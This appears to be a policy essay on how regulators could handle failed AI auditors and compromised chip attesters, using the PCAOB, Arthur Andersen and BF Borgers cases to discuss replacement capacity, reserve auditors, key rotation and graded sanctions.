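The four biggest accounting firms had deficiencies in 50 of 255 inspected audits in 2024 and in only 20 of 256 in 2025. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026) estimates that a drop this large had a one in 14,000 probability of occurring by chance. EY attributes its improvement to a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. The blog post suggests that inspectors at the PCAOB, the US audit regulator, have become more lenient, because the SEC replaced all but one of its board members, cut its budget and made it reduce its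 staff. Firms can also challenge draft findings in private, so outsiders can't see which ones the board removed.

The post describes this as speculation. But regulators elsewhere have not seen the same improvement. Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems* reports that, across 52 jurisdictions, the share of inspected audits of listed companies with at least one finding has risen since 2022. It's hard to know which explanation is right, and an AI inspectorate that kept its drafts secret would leave the public with the same uncertainty.

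To make such a body harder to capture, Brundage and colleagues would let several governments appoint and remove its board members, give it several sources of funding, and reserve a significant share of seats for people from outside the AI and auditing industries. Governments would need time to agree on these arrangements.

An AI inspectorate would also have to work much faster than the PCAOB. According to Bloomberg Law's *BF Borgers Collapse Reveals Uncomfortable Truth About Accounting*, reports the PCAOB published in late 2023 covered audits from 2022, mostly of accounts for 2021. An AI developer may replace its best model several times in two years, so inspectors would do better to review an audit while it is still under way.

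### Who could refuse an auditor's reports

When a browser rejects a certificate, the connection fails, but an AI model keeps running when an agency rejects a report about it. The rejection constrains the developer only if the developer needs an acceptable report to do something it wants to do.

The SEC has this kind of power because public companies have to file audited accounts with it. On 3 May 2024 it barred BF Borgers, and from that day no company could include the firm's audits in a new annual report. The investigation took much longer, since the faulty work dated back to January 2021.

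| Who refuses | What the developer wants from it | Likely speed | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker, for comparison | Working connections to a website | Hours | Innocent sites lose visitors |
| Illinois | Permission to operate in the state | Months or years, through a court | No power to reject an auditor directly |
| EU AI Office | Access to the European market | Weeks or months | No list of approved auditors from which to remove one |
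| Insurer | Cover against claims | The next renewal, often within a year | A rich developer can go without |
| Government buyer | Contracts | Immediate for new contracts | No hold over developers that don't sell to governments |
| Treaty body | The other parties' cooperation | As fast as they can agree | No such body exists |

With a small change to its law, Illinois could handle failed auditors more like the SEC does. DLA Piper notes that a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. If the statement were valid only with a report from an approved auditor, removing an auditor from the approved list would immediately affect the developers that rely on it. A draft federal bill, the Great American AI Act, would have the government license and oversee the bodies that audit large developers, and the government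 could presumably withdraw those licences.

The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a general-purpose model and can fine it up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. If the AI Office lost confidence in an outside evaluator, it could ignore that evaluator's work and test the model itself. This would protect Europe, but other governments might continue to accept the evaluator's work.

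Government buyers could act soonest, since they can set conditions in their own contracts. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits before buying AI for sensitive uses such as health and defence, and suggest that governments could specify the auditor's accreditation. They acknowledge that this would not reach every developer. Safe Superintelligence, for example, has not prioritised selling to outside customers.

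Insurers are less certain to help. Some have begun to exclude AI-related harm from their policies, while others sell special cover for it. An insurer that distrusted an auditor could charge that auditor's clients more, but it would have little reason to tell competing insurers why.

Under a treaty, rejecting another country's auditor would amount to an accusation, and that country would probably dispute it. The parties could agree in advance that each may reject a limited number of auditors without giving a reason, as lawyers in some countries can reject jurors. A government could abuse this right to get rid of a good auditor, so the limit would have to be low.

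Attesters are easier to reject than auditors, because software checks their reports. A regulator could remove a chip maker's root certificate or a generation of chips from its verifier within hours, and reports from those chips would fail the next check. But the chips would keep running. To stop them, the regulator would need cooperation from the data centre's customers or power supplier, or an inspector on site.

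### Arthur Andersen and BF Borgers

A grand jury indicted Andersen in March 2002 for destroying evidence about Enron. Andersen was then the fourth-largest accounting firm in the United States, with about 2,400 public companies as clients. A jury convicted it on 15 June, and the SEC (2002) announced that Andersen would stop its work for public companies by 31 August, less than six months after the indictment.

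To ease the transition, the SEC kept accepting new audits from Andersen as long as the firm gave assurances about their quality. Clients that couldn't or wouldn't get a signed report from Andersen could meet the filing deadline with unaudited accounts, and generally had 60 days to replace them with audited ones (SEC 2002). Companies selling shares to the public for the first time did not get this extra time.

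GAO (2003), the audit office of the US Congress, traced 1,085 of Andersen's public clients to their new auditors. The four remaining large firms took 87% of these clients. Of the 86 clients with assets above $5 billion, 85 went to one of the four. Among clients with assets under $100 million, 29% chose a smaller firm.

Andersen's clients found new auditors, but no other firm took its place as the fifth large one. *GAO Says Four Accounting Firms Is Enough* (Treasury & Risk, 2008) describes a survey in which 82% of large public companies said they had a choice of three auditors or fewer. The GAO saw no significant harm yet but warned that losing another large firm would reduce their choice further. The Supreme Court overturned Andersen's conviction in 2005, too late to save the firm.

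BF Borgers was much smaller, and the SEC barred it at once. This left its clients short of time because quarterly reports were due within days. The SEC (2024) extended the usual five-day grace period to 30 days, partly because there was "a finite number of qualified replacement accountants". According to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump Media Auditor’s End Puts Corporate Clients in Market Void* (2024), the firm's biggest client, Trump Media, quickly found another auditor. Hundreds of small companies were still looking, and their association with a disgraced auditor made the search harder.

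### Losing one of four AI auditors

AI developers would find it harder to replace an auditor than Andersen's clients did. Suppose seven developers each need one full audit a year, and four auditors can each complete two. If the regulator strikes off an auditor with two clients, the remaining three auditors have room for only one of them.

The other three auditors can do six audits a year. In the first year, they need to do the usual seven and repeat the struck-off auditor's last two, which makes nine. Three audits are still waiting at the end of the year, and the queue grows by one every year until the auditors expand or a new one enters the market. If the same total capacity and work had been split equally among three auditors instead of four, removing one would leave about four audits waiting.

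The failed auditor's old reports would all be unreliable if it had invented test results, but might still be sound if it had leaked a client's secrets. After the BF Borgers case, the SEC required new annual reports to contain freshly audited figures for every year they covered, but did not automatically require companies to amend old filings. An AI regulator could be even more selective and repeat only the audits of systems that are still in use or whose model files are public. To repeat an audit, the developer would need to have kept the exact version that the first auditor examined.

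Before starting, a new auditor would also need time to check for conflicts of interest, agree on a contract, get its staff through background checks and learn how the developer works. Brundage and colleagues propose vetting auditors thoroughly and dividing the most sensitive information among several of them. Both measures protect secrets but would slow replacement. If the work required government security clearances, these alone could take months.

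The quickest solution would be for the remaining auditors to hire the failed auditor's staff, as other accounting firms did with many people from Andersen. This makes sense if a few managers were to blame, but it would have been a poor idea at a firm where staff routinely copied old working papers.

Some auditors might not want the clients left without an auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors could face liability out of proportion to their fees and turn down the riskiest work. They suggest limited legal protection for auditors who follow established good practice, as long as someone remains liable for any harm.

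If developers competed for the available auditors, the richest would probably get them first, so the regulator should send auditors to the most dangerous systems first. While developers wait for an auditor, the regulator could let them keep running their existing models but not release more capable ones. The SEC made a similar distinction when it gave Andersen's existing public clients more time but excluded first-time share sales.

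### New keys or new chips

After an attester fails, the owners of its chips may be able to keep them, depending on which secret leaked:

- **A key that depends on the firmware version.** A firmware update gives an AMD processor a new key, so operators have to update and restart their machines but can keep them.
- **The secret fused into the chip.** Software can't change it, so the operator has to replace the processor or the regulator has to rely on other evidence.
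- **The maker's root key.** The chips can stay, but every verifier has to install the maker's new root and delete the old one, which some will do late or never.
- **The key that signs firmware.** A chip normally checks new firmware against a public key, or its fingerprint, built into the hardware. If the private key leaks, the maker needs a spare that it built in from the start.

New keys don't help against an attack such as TEE.fail, because an operator with the same cheap equipment can extract them too. They also don't help if the regulator no longer trusts the maker, since the maker would certify the new keys.

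Replacing chips would be expensive. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators, eight to a server, has 12,500 servers and typically 25,000 host processors. If a host processor costs $10,000 and an accelerator $30,000, replacing all the host processors would cost $250 million and replacing all the accelerators would cost $3 billion. The new processors might not fit the old circuit boards, and the maker would need months to supply them. The realistic response for most regulators would be to seal the building and send inspectors.

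### Short-lived reports, reserve auditors and graded sanctions

If audit reports expired sooner, a removed auditor's opinions would mislead fewer people. Some insurers and foreign customers will not hear about the removal, just as many programs never check whether a CA has revoked a certificate. But if every report expired after three months, each developer would need four full audits a year, which would cost roughly four times as much and require more auditors than are available. It would be better to do one full audit a year and a short check every quarter to confirm that its conclusions still hold. The regulator should also be able to extend reports from auditors it still trusts, so that honest developers are not left without a valid report while they wait for an auditor.

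Each developer could have a reserve auditor, with a signed contract and vetted staff, that does a small part of the audit each year to stay familiar with the company. If each reserve auditor cost about as much as the cheapest kind of audit Brundage and colleagues describe, seven developers would pay a total of $2.1–4.2 million a year. The arrangement would also give another organisation access to each developer's secrets.

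Reserve auditors are useful only if they have time to take over the work. In the example, the three remaining auditors would have to complete nine audits in the first year, or three each. Together, the four auditors would therefore need enough staff for 12 audits a year, although an ordinary year requires only seven. At $1 million per audit, the spare capacity would cost about $5 million a year. In ordinary years, the spare staff could repeat parts of other auditors' work, which would help the regulator find a bad auditor.

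Graded sanctions would let a regulator act against an auditor before it could manage without that auditor. The PCAOB keeps certain criticisms of a firm private unless the firm fails to fix the problems within 12 months, which gives firms a strong reason to fix them. In March 2026 it published criticisms that one firm had not dealt with in time (PCAOB, 2026). An AI regulator could start with private criticism and go on to bar the audit firm from taking new clients, suspend a lead auditor, or require another auditor to countersign the firm's reports.

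The drawback of giving a weak auditor time to improve is that people keep relying on it without knowing about the problem. A regulator with only four auditors will also be tempted to keep issuing warnings instead of removing one. It should therefore announce in advance which acts will lead to immediate removal, such as inventing test results or hiding a break-in. The SEC's settlement with BF Borgers gave the firm no time to improve.
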